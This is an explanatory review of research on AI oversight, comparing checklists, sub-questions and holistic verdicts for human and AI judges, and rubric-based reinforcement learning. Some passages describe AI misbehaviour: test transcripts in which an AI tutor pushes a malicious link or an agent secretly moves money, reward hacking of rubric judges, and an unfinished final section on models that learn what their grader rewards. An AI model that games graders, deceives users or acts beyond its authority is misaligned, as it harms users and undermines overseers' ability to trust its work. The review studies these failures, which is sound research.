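*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of sub-questions for AI oversight. The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit people with experience of rating AI systems but no particular expertise in the subjects. The items, each with a known answer, included factual questions, science problems, long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. People had to answer the question themselves on most items, and judged an AI system's behaviour only on the transcripts.

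The researchers tested subtasks on the items where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence in its own answers. As in Shi and colleagues' procedure, people answered only the subtasks where the model's confidence was low, and the model assembled the final answer.

With subtasks, 26.3% of individual responses were correct, compared with 28.4% from people working without AI assistance. The paper's introduction states that subtasks improved accuracy on these items, but its raw results don't support that. Taking the majority answer for each item gives these counts:

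| Type of item | Items | Correct without assistance | Correct with subtasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions requiring a search | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Possible deception by an AI | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 |

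The whole deficit comes from the deception items. On the other 105 items, people got 34 right on their own and 36 with subtasks.

The method failed completely on deception because GPT-5-mini wrote the wrong questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and checking payments.

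Someone who always answered "not suspicious" would have been right about the honest transcripts, about a third of the full collection, so getting all 17 wrong suggests that many of the final answers did not address the question. Current models would probably write better subtasks than GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and telling the model to keep track of the original question might prevent this mistake.

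The gains are also hard to attribute to people, because the model answered about 80% of all subtasks and more than 99% of those about long stories. On the stories, the final answers were no more accurate than the model's own. The factual questions are better evidence, because people answered nearly half of those subtasks. They got 11 of 20 questions right, compared with 9 for people without assistance and 6 for the model alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that these questions split naturally into separate searches. That is plausible, but a difference of two questions could easily be luck.

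Another group saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, and 38.3% of their responses were correct. These suggestions helped mainly when the model was right. When it was wrong, 61% of responses adopted one of them. Xu and colleagues argue that subtasks caused less of this over-reliance because people didn't see the model's answers. However, they describe an interface that displayed the model's answer to each subtask. People may have relied on it less for some other reason, such as having to type their own response to the uncertain subtasks.

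### Reading answers instead of giving them

People can also benefit from sub-questions that someone else has answered. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested this with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They first decided without help, then saw one of four kinds of feedback and decided again. Five bilingual annotators provided the correct answers, and the researchers chose translations on which the annotators largely agreed.

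One group received a table of questions about the English text. An AI system answered each question twice, once from the original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. Colours showed whether the two answers matched. For instance, if the translation changed the isolation period in the guidance from ten days to two, the answers to a question about the length of isolation would differ.

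The question table improved accuracy significantly more than highlighting errors or giving an AI-written explanation of the translation's quality. People also rated it the most helpful and the least mentally demanding. This is the clearest gain in non-expert accuracy in any of these studies. Like the fact-based instructions in the Victorian jury experiment, the questions were specific to the case being judged.

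However, participants couldn't read Spanish, so the table gave them information as well as structure. Another group saw the whole translation turned back into English, without questions, and also became more accurate. Ki and colleagues report significant advantages for the question table over highlights and explanations, but not over the back-translation alone. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from being able to read the translation at all. Accuracy was also limited. Only 25 of the 73 participants made the right decision more than 70% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time.

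Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that answers from an AI can also do harm. Participants judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with labels from high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Different groups of participants saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

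On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quotations from sources raised this to 73.3%. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict on each claim, they were not significantly more accurate than people without help. People who saw this full analysis were right up to 86% of the time when the AI's overall verdict was correct, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Answered sub-questions can evidently make a wrong conclusion more persuasive.

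Practice seems to have helped more than any of the displays. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters on the full set of 1,918 sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing the full analysis with the AI's verdicts and confidence reduced it. A display that helps new overseers may therefore stop helping them, or make them less accurate, a few months later.

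Jain and colleagues had all of these participants judge single sentences because reliable labels were easier to collect for sentences. The study shows what information helps people judge a sentence, but not whether they would judge a whole response better by going through it sentence by sentence.

### Rubrics and fragments

Studies of people using rubrics on AI outputs have mostly compared one rubric with another. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether AI-written rubrics match human ones, includes a study of two annotators with experience in evaluating language systems. They chose the better of two responses for 100 items. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

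This shows that a bad list of questions can make judgments much less accurate, but not that a good list improves them, because no reported condition had the annotators work without a rubric. If they would have scored 90% on their own, the human-written rubrics added almost nothing and the other rubrics greatly reduced their accuracy. If they would have scored 60%, the human-written rubrics helped a great deal.

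*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did include a holistic condition, though for a different task. The Evalet system helps developers check the work of an AI judge. It picks out fragments of an output, describes what each contributes and marks it as good or bad. Ten people who had worked on projects with language models reviewed AI-written advertisements and short horror stories, using both this version and one that gave each output an overall score and explanation.

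Participants reported an average of 3.4 problems in the AI judge's evaluations with the fragments and 2.3 with overall scores, a statistically significant difference. These included places where participants disagreed with the AI judge or thought it was inconsistent, and no expert checked whether they were right. The result is therefore good evidence that fragments make an evaluation easier to question, but not that the participants' objections were justified.

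However, participants found fewer problems in the advertisements and stories themselves with fragments (an average of 2.7) than with overall scores (3.6), though this difference could be due to chance. Several said that with fragments they tended to lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as how a story held together. Participants were more confident that they could fix the problems they found with fragments, perhaps because an awkward sentence is easier to change than a weak plot.

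Kim and colleagues also asked participants to correct known faults in the AI judge, then measured how often the correction worked on test cases:

| Task | With fragments | With overall scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Horror stories | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Average of the two | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Only five people did each task with each version, so Kim and colleagues ran no significance tests. The 4.3-point advantage on advertisements is too small to mean much, and overall scores did better on stories by a larger margin. The result on stories was partly due to a limitation of the software. Participants had to use whole fragments as examples of what the AI judge should change, even when only a few words were relevant, whereas the version with overall scores let them select the exact words.

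### The comparison that is still missing

The experiments differ most in who answered the sub-questions and what the researchers compared them with:

| Study | Who wrote the sub-questions | Who answered them | Closest holistic comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ought | Experts | Participants, one step each | One judgment on a claim with quotations |
| He and colleagues | AI system | Participants, with AI advice | A one-step check with AI advice |
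| Xu and colleagues | AI model | Mostly the AI model | People without AI assistance |
| Ki and colleagues | AI system | AI system | The same person's verdict before any help |
| *RubricBench* | People or an AI model | Experienced annotators | None |

None of these studies compared non-experts who themselves answered every question on a good, expert-written list about an AI output with similar people who judged the output as a whole. Having non-experts answer such a list is the version of the proposal most like a judge's route to verdict, and the jury research supports it most.

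A good experiment would need a third group who could question an AI model about the output, because sub-questions that improve on unaided judgment but not on an ordinary conversation with a model would be of little practical use. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies in which none of the forms of help it tested made people more accurate overall than such a conversation did.

A study would also need to include some of the tasks without clear criteria that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Researchers tend to avoid such tasks because scoring answers requires an answer key, but a gain on clear-cut tasks might not carry over to judging whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion. Researchers could plant a flaw in such an experiment, so that they know the correct verdict even though finding the flaw takes judgment.

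Cost is not a serious obstacle to running such a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 independent judgments from each group. Xu and colleagues' unaided participants judged about 18 items each in 53 minutes, for £15 an hour. At that rate, three groups would cost about £2,800 in wages. Judgments by the same person or about the same item are not fully independent, so a study might need two or three times as many, and checking long reports would take longer than answering short questions. Even so, paying experts to write the questions and the answer key would probably cost more than paying the participants.

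## AI judges: checklists against single verdicts

Researchers have come much closer to a clean comparison of checklists and single verdicts with AI judges than with people, because a model can judge the same output both ways without remembering its first answer. Developers also now leave much of their everyday evaluation to AI judges, so the results matter in their own right.

### From criteria to a score

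Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, describe a typical checklist judge. Prosa is a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations between Brazilian users and chatbots. For each conversation, a model read the user's request and three strong replies, then wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria for a good reply. A judge model then received the conversation, a new reply and the whole list, and answered yes or no to each item. A chatbot's score is the share of items it passed across all conversations:

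score = 100 × items passed / items asked

The researchers also removed about 35% of the criteria. These included criteria that all the chatbots passed or all of them failed, criteria on which a judge changed its answer between identical runs, and criteria that the two best chatbots failed but the worst one passed.

Three judges from different developers ranked 16 chatbots with this method and with a single score from 1 to 10. With single scores, the two judges that differed most gave only seven chatbots the same rank. With the full checklists they agreed on 14, and with the shortened ones on all 16.

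This gain is less impressive than it sounds. The rankings based on single scores already had an average correlation of 0.986, so most of the disagreements were small. As in *LongEval*, some of the gain may come from averaging more answers. The researchers used the same judges and chatbots to choose which criteria to drop, so 14 is a fairer figure than 16. The comparison also measures only agreement, not accuracy.

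### What a list of claims leaves out

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the accuracy of holistic and atomic judges in a closely matched test. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported. The holistic judge assessed the answer as a whole, using a short rubric that covered points such as correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. The atomic judge split the answer into separate claims and checked each one against the reference before giving its verdict. The two judges' instructions were about equally detailed.

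One dataset, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several interpretations. Half of the candidate answers were complete, and the other half covered only some of the interpretations. Zhang also tested a third method, in which the judge split up the reference answer and checked whether the candidate covered each part:

| Judge | Splits the candidate answer | Single verdict | Splits the reference answer |
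| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Judges that gave a single verdict were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than atomic judges, which split the candidate answer into parts. A judge that called every answer fully supported would have scored 50%, and two of the atomic judges did little better. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers.

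One of Zhang's examples shows why. The reference answer gives the dates when Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment and when the states ratified it, but the candidate answer gives only the ratification date. Splitting the candidate into claims produces a single correct claim, so everything on the list passes and the missing date is never checked. Splitting the reference produces an item for each date, so the judge can see that the candidate lacks one.

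The same weakness appeared on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions whose answers are long lists, where the single verdict was 1.75 to 7 points more accurate. In TruthfulQA, the wrong answers state common misconceptions, so the misconception appears on the list of claims to check. On that dataset, splitting the candidate answer into claims was at least as accurate as the single verdict for all four judges, and about three points more accurate for two of them.

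Zhang's holistic rubric mentioned completeness and the main atomic instructions did not, which could have made the comparison unfair. Zhang then added completeness to the atomic instructions and retested Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 rows. Its accuracy with those instructions stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% using three versions of the holistic rubric.

Which method is more accurate also depends on the labelling standard. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones as fully supported. By those labels, each of the three judges tested got only one or two more answers right by splitting the candidate answer than by giving a single verdict. A developer therefore has to decide whether an omission counts as an error before choosing what to split.

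The questions also mattered most to the less accurate judges. Splitting the candidate answer lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 7 points compared with a single verdict, and splitting the reference raised it by 12.5. For GPT-4.1, the loss was 15.5 points and the gain was 21. Opus had less room to improve, which may explain its smaller gain but not its smaller loss. If people follow the same pattern, the quality of the list will affect non-experts' accuracy more than experts'.

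Most overseers have no reference answer to split into checklist items. A reviewer who divides the solar energy report into claims will check the efficiency figure and the hurricane rating, but won't notice that the report never mentions how quickly the cells degrade. To catch that omission, someone has to list what a good report should cover before reading this one.

### The same checks in different formats

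Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, separated what a checklist asks for from how the judge uses it. Their main test used security reports on 12 invented cloud computing systems, each with two planted problems. Of the reports, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw, such as a missed or invented problem. The judge could compare each report with a full inventory of the system.

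The researchers wrote six checks for each system and had an AI model write another twelve. The judge either answered each check yes or no, read all of them as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, or scored each from 1 to 5. These are the shares of correct reports that passed:

| Checks | Yes-or-no checklist | One paragraph, overall verdict | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
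| Six written by hand | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

All six combinations caught every flawed report. The format made almost no difference, but nearly all the correct reports passed or nearly none did, depending on the content of the checks. The model-written checks included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge also made little difference, although all three judges were Claude models.

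The researchers also asked for a verdict without giving any criteria. Every judge passed all the correct reports, but also passed most of the reports with a missed problem (100% for Claude Sonnet, 83% for Claude Haiku and 75% for Claude Opus). As in Zhang's experiment, the judges tended to overlook omissions when they weren't told what to look for.

The perfect record of the hand-written checks overstates their accuracy, because their author knew which problems each system contained. Asgari and colleagues later added to each inventory a real security problem that the author hadn't planned for, and the checks caught none of the 12 reports that left it out.

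Developers can easily miss an overly strict checklist if they test it mainly on planted errors. A shorter model-written checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the test reports were flawed, its accuracy would be 89%. If half were flawed, its accuracy would be 52%, about the same as a coin toss.

The results were less favourable to checklists on two datasets that people had labelled. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains summaries and answers based on supplied sources. Claude Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset. Half of the items in each were sound, so overall accuracy is the average of the share of sound items passed and the share of flawed items caught:

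| Judge's instructions | Accuracy on SummEdits | Accuracy on RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Three checks | 82% | 85% |
| Six checks | 80% | 76% |
| Ten checks | 80% | 68% |

None of the checklists clearly improved on an overall verdict, and the longest one did much worse on RAGTruth. It caught 95% of the flawed items there, up from 88% without checks, but passed only 41% of the sound ones, down from 81%.

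Format did matter in this case. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of the sound items, and was much less likely to reject good work than when it answered item by item. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing the two formats with identical criteria.

The two tasks probably gave different results because the hand-written security checks were clearer than the RAGTruth checks. The security checks concerned definite facts, so each had an obvious answer. One of the RAGTruth checks ruled out any conclusion that went beyond what the source directly supported, and more than half of the 40 sound answers to questions failed it. Combining several passages into an answer nearly always requires a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted. A judge reading the paragraph could treat a slight overstatement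 as minor, but the checklist rejected any item that failed even one check.

If a checklist judge seems too harsh, the developer should look for and fix checks that the task doesn't require before replacing the model. Even a few correct verdicts can help a lot. After Claude Opus saw 36 labelled reports and revised the model-written security checks, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%.

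### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Developers who have no correct verdicts to check against might use disagreement among judges to decide which parts of a scoring guide to clarify. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI judges from three companies. They divided each scoring guide into smaller criteria and had a model rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most, to make them clearer. For comparison, the model also rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

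On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges, corrected for chance, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other criteria instead left it at 0.572, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the judges' scores did not move closer to those of human experts. The correlation between the two was 0.501 before the disputed criteria were rewritten and 0.494 after. On medical conversations and everyday chat, neither agreement among the judges nor correlation with the experts clearly improved.

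Clarifying an unclear criterion means choosing one of its possible meanings. The judges may then all apply that meaning even if the experts had another in mind. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

They also tested whether simply laying out a scoring guide as a list helps when each judge still gives one score, and it didn't. Agreement with the experts fell slightly on the summaries, by an amount that could be due to chance, and was the same to three decimal places on the other two datasets.

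Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared single scores with checklists that the judge answered item by item. They used older models and measured agreement with human scores by a form of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones:

| Judge | Essays, single score | Essays, checklist | Summaries, single score | Summaries, checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
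| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The checklist sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest agreement on both tasks when it gave a single score, and the checklist raised its agreement on both. This is further evidence, though from only one model, that weaker judges benefit more from good questions.

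The researchers' own method did far better on the essays, with agreement of 0.68 to 0.72 for all four models. It fixes the checklist in advance, makes the judge cite evidence from the text, and uses 200 essays scored by people to learn how to turn the answers into a score. The other methods didn't have those scored essays in this comparison, so part of the gain must come from them. Hong and colleagues report that further tests show the scored essays don't explain all of it.

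### How well models answer a single item

A checklist can't work if the judge gets the individual items wrong. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a benchmark called RuVerBench to measure how often AI judges get them right. It has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion, one piece of AI work, and a human label for whether the work meets the criterion. The work consists of research reports and much longer records of coding agents' actions. Accuracy here means the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that the judge labels correctly, so a judge that always answers yes gets 50%.

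| | Research reports | Coding records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best models were about as accurate as trained people. This gives some support to the idea that each sub-question is easier to answer than the whole, but Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous, or made up of several conditions. They also didn't ask for overall verdicts, so the benchmark can't show whether reliable answers to the items lead to a better verdict.

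The models' two main kinds of mistake were accepting work that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, an assistant had instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. It refused to reveal a key but explained the rule to the user. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided disclosing its hidden instructions, and it answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret. This looks very much like a halo effect, where credit for a good decision carries over to a bad one.

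Asking several questions at once can also reduce accuracy. With four or five criteria in one request, every model tested became less accurate on the coding records, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. Developers usually ask the whole list at once to save money, as Malaquias Junior and colleagues did. This is probably fine for a chatbot's reply but risky for a long record of an agent's work.

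Having the same model judge an item several times and taking the majority answer also helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, but using different models may. Pairs of leading models shared only about 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records. If those percentages are the errors both models made, out of all the errors made by either, the overlap is still three or four times what we would expect from independent errors. As with Kohli's panel, a second model therefore adds less than an independent judge would.

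### When the items and the verdict disagree

In Asgari and colleagues' RAGTruth experiment, when an AI judge's overall verdict disagreed with its ten-item checklist, the overall verdict was usually right. The judge assessed 80 sound and 80 flawed responses. In two runs, the checklist rejected 29 and 34 sound responses that the judge had passed when it gave an overall verdict without checks. The checklist never passed a sound response that the overall verdict had rejected, and it caught only about five or six more flawed responses than the overall verdict did.

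Following Rule 49 and letting specific answers override the overall verdict would have made the judge less accurate. But the same policy would have worked well on the security reports, because the hand-written checks caught missed problems that the overall verdicts did not. Whether the policy helps depends on whether the task really requires the failed item, which neither the item answers nor the overall verdict can settle.

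A judge can contradict itself on a single item. Han and Kim tested a criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting entirely of such questions failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna recorded the same wrong answer without an explanation. This was one invented test case. The likely cause is that "yes" meant something was absent, which is easy to avoid when wording criteria. Asking for a short explanation would also make such errors easier to find.

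### Choosing between research proposals

In most of these experiments, the judge had something to check the work against, such as a reference answer, an inventory or a source. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a task without that support. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, models predicted which one experienced researchers would prefer. Human experts would agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and none of the others did clearly better than chance.

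They did try structured criteria, but only in a limited way. Some models received the rubric that the human researchers had used, which describes five levels of quality and explains how to weigh the research question against the proposed approach. For the five leading models, accuracy was:

| Model | No rubric | With the rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
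| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

All five improved, although with so few pairs each figure could be off by about ten points. For most of them, the rubric only raised accuracy from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

The models still gave one overall preference. They did not first score the research question and the approach separately in any of the experiment's four conditions, although the human researchers had given both scores. Kahneman's army interviews suggest that scoring them separately first might help, and this would be easy to test.

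Models also don't always follow the rubric they are given. The rubric asked judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its original question. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that criterion 42% of the time. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Hiding irrelevant information may work better than telling a judge to ignore it.

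### How far an AI judge resembles a juror

A juror without legal training may not know what a legal term means. A leading AI model has probably read more law than most lawyers, so definitions are less likely to be the problem. But it doesn't know what the particular task requires, and it may apply its own standard when the instructions leave that open. Claude Opus did this when it wrote checks demanding security advice that nobody had asked for, and jurors did something similar when they misread the rule on self-defence. A precise question helps both kinds of judge because it leaves less room for their own assumptions.

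The order in which AI judges read material can also affect their judgments. On the research proposals, swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Developers can reduce this effect by running the judge in both orders and averaging the results.

Other weaknesses of juries are easier to avoid with AI judges. Most of the juries given a decision tree for DNA evidence ignored it, but a developer can make an AI judge answer every item on a checklist. Jurors have also sat through the trial before they answer any question, whereas a developer can ask an AI judge each question in a new session, without showing it the other answers or the purpose of the review.

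Discussion is harder to replace, because jurors correct one another's mistakes while panels of AI judges usually just vote. The researchers who rated the safety proposals discussed their scores in pairs, and Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal. Discussion didn't raise agreement with other researchers overall, but agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that people were strongly confident in.

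AI judges often evaluate work by models from their own developer, which is a possible conflict of interest. When the Prosa judges gave single scores, Google's judge ranked a Google model first and OpenAI's judge ranked an OpenAI model first. That might be favouritism, although a Brazilian company's judge also ranked the OpenAI model first. With the shortened checklists, all three judges agreed on the winner. Specific questions may leave less room for a judge to favour its own developer's work. But an OpenAI model wrote the questions, so the judges' agreement can't show that the ranking was fair.

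## Who writes the questions, and what happens when a model is trained on the answers

The hand-written security checks for AI judges worked well partly because their author knew which problems each report should mention. Most people who write checklists don't know this, and the people they are checking may have reasons to influence what goes on the list. In court, lawyers argue openly over what the list should include. The fifth premise is that the list covers what matters, even when someone has shaped the work to satisfy it.

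### How lawyers fight over a verdict form

Fish and Green advise lawyers who defend trade secret cases to ask for specific questions, because each one gives the jury another chance to find that the plaintiff has failed to prove something. They also suggest asking only about the elements where the defence is strongest. A defendant who found the information on a public website would want a question about whether it was secret, but would gain little from one about whether it was valuable. Such a form could direct the jury to the plaintiff's weakest point even if every question on it were fair.

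The wording can matter as much as the choice of questions. In a 2023 case that Fish and Green describe, jurors answered a question about whether the plaintiff had proved that it owned "any" of the trade secrets in dispute. An appeals court upheld the verdict partly because the evidence supported at least one of them. If the form had included a separate question for each secret, the plaintiff would have needed evidence for every one it wanted to rely on. The order of the questions also matters, as in another case where the jury decided at the start that the plaintiff had no trade secret and so never answered whether the defendants had misused one.

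This advice fits the usual view that special verdicts help defendants. Lombardero argues that they help plaintiffs, because jurors can't reject a complicated claim as a whole. Both views can be right, depending on what the jurors would have done without the questions. The questions make a juror who would have overlooked a weak element more likely to find for the defendant, while a juror who would have dismissed the whole claim as far-fetched may discover that she accepts every part of it. The experiments in *Diverging Decisions?* fit the usual view, but they used a single case.

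A checklist for AI outputs usually has nobody to challenge it as an opposing lawyer would, and training can find gaps in the list by trial and error, without anyone having to argue for them.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

When developers train a language model on a checklist, the model writes several answers to the same request, and an AI judge marks each answer against the list. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score is usually a weighted sum of the items, with credit for including desirable features and avoiding undesirable ones.

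One such experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ran 300 rounds of training with 64 requests per round and eight answers per request, or about 154,000 scored answers.

The danger is reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yun He and others had seen signs of it by 2025, when models fooled rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured the problem by training a small open model on medical and scientific questions, with its answers marked by either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's marks.

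At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the items the judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model appeared to be learning mostly how to benefit from the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

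The weak judge typically gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, implied a point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often. Splitting up items with several requirements would probably prevent some of these errors.

### Good scores for worse answers

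A better judge can't make up for gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

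The probable reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. But this evidence is correlational, and the verdicts on overall quality came from AI models, which may have penalized the longer answers more than a doctor would.

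*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used criteria written by doctors, which the researchers kept out of training. An AI judge applied these to measure appropriateness, such as whether an answer clearly told someone to seek emergency care. Coverage is the score on the more detailed kind of checklist that the model was learning to satisfy. The results for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, were:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
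| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After ordinary checklist training, the model's coverage rose but its appropriateness fell by more than half. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the training had improved the model. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

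The researchers found signs of the problem before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore omit the crucial advice and more than recover the lost points by mentioning something else in passing. Any developer could run this test on a new checklist with little effort.

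The result that most weakens the case for decomposition is that one overall score did about as well as the best grouped method. The judge still read every item, so the list itself was useful, but rewarding each item separately did harm. Similarly, in the RAGTruth experiment, an AI judge rejected good work less often when it read the checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict.

The researchers attribute the loss in appropriateness to adding up the items, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the lists leave out. Both probably contribute. Changing only how the items were combined recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. When the researchers merged all the items into a single group, so that no item could make up for another, appropriateness still reached only 36.9. Much of the remaining loss may come from the items' content. However, the merged version also gave the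 model less to learn from, because many answers to the same request got identical scores.

Checklist training doesn't always make answers worse. In the same study, appropriateness rose by 16 points on writing tasks, and judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's writing. But appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general conversation. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

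### Attempts to repair the reward

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fell while the total rose, because training favoured the aspects of quality with the most items. To correct this, they compare answers on each aspect separately. They also use overall preferences between answers to help fill in aspects the rubric has missed. They report generally better answers in chat, science and medicine.

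*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random rubric items at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to one fixed list. But this can't add items that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts, which seems more promising for omissions.

Stopping training early can also help. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how the model wrote with and without the rubric in front of it. When the two stopped becoming more alike, the panel's scores had usually stopped improving. The weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training, so they could not be used to decide when to stop. Stopping at the best point limits the damage but does not improve the rubric.

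Another option is to train the model to imitate example answers instead of using the checklist as a reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained this way on answers from the same medical collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. However, this method needs good examples, and the larger imitation-trained model in the study lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science.

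### Models that side with their grader

A model can score well on a checklist because it does what its developers want, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour will look the same in both cases.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to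 a supervisor.

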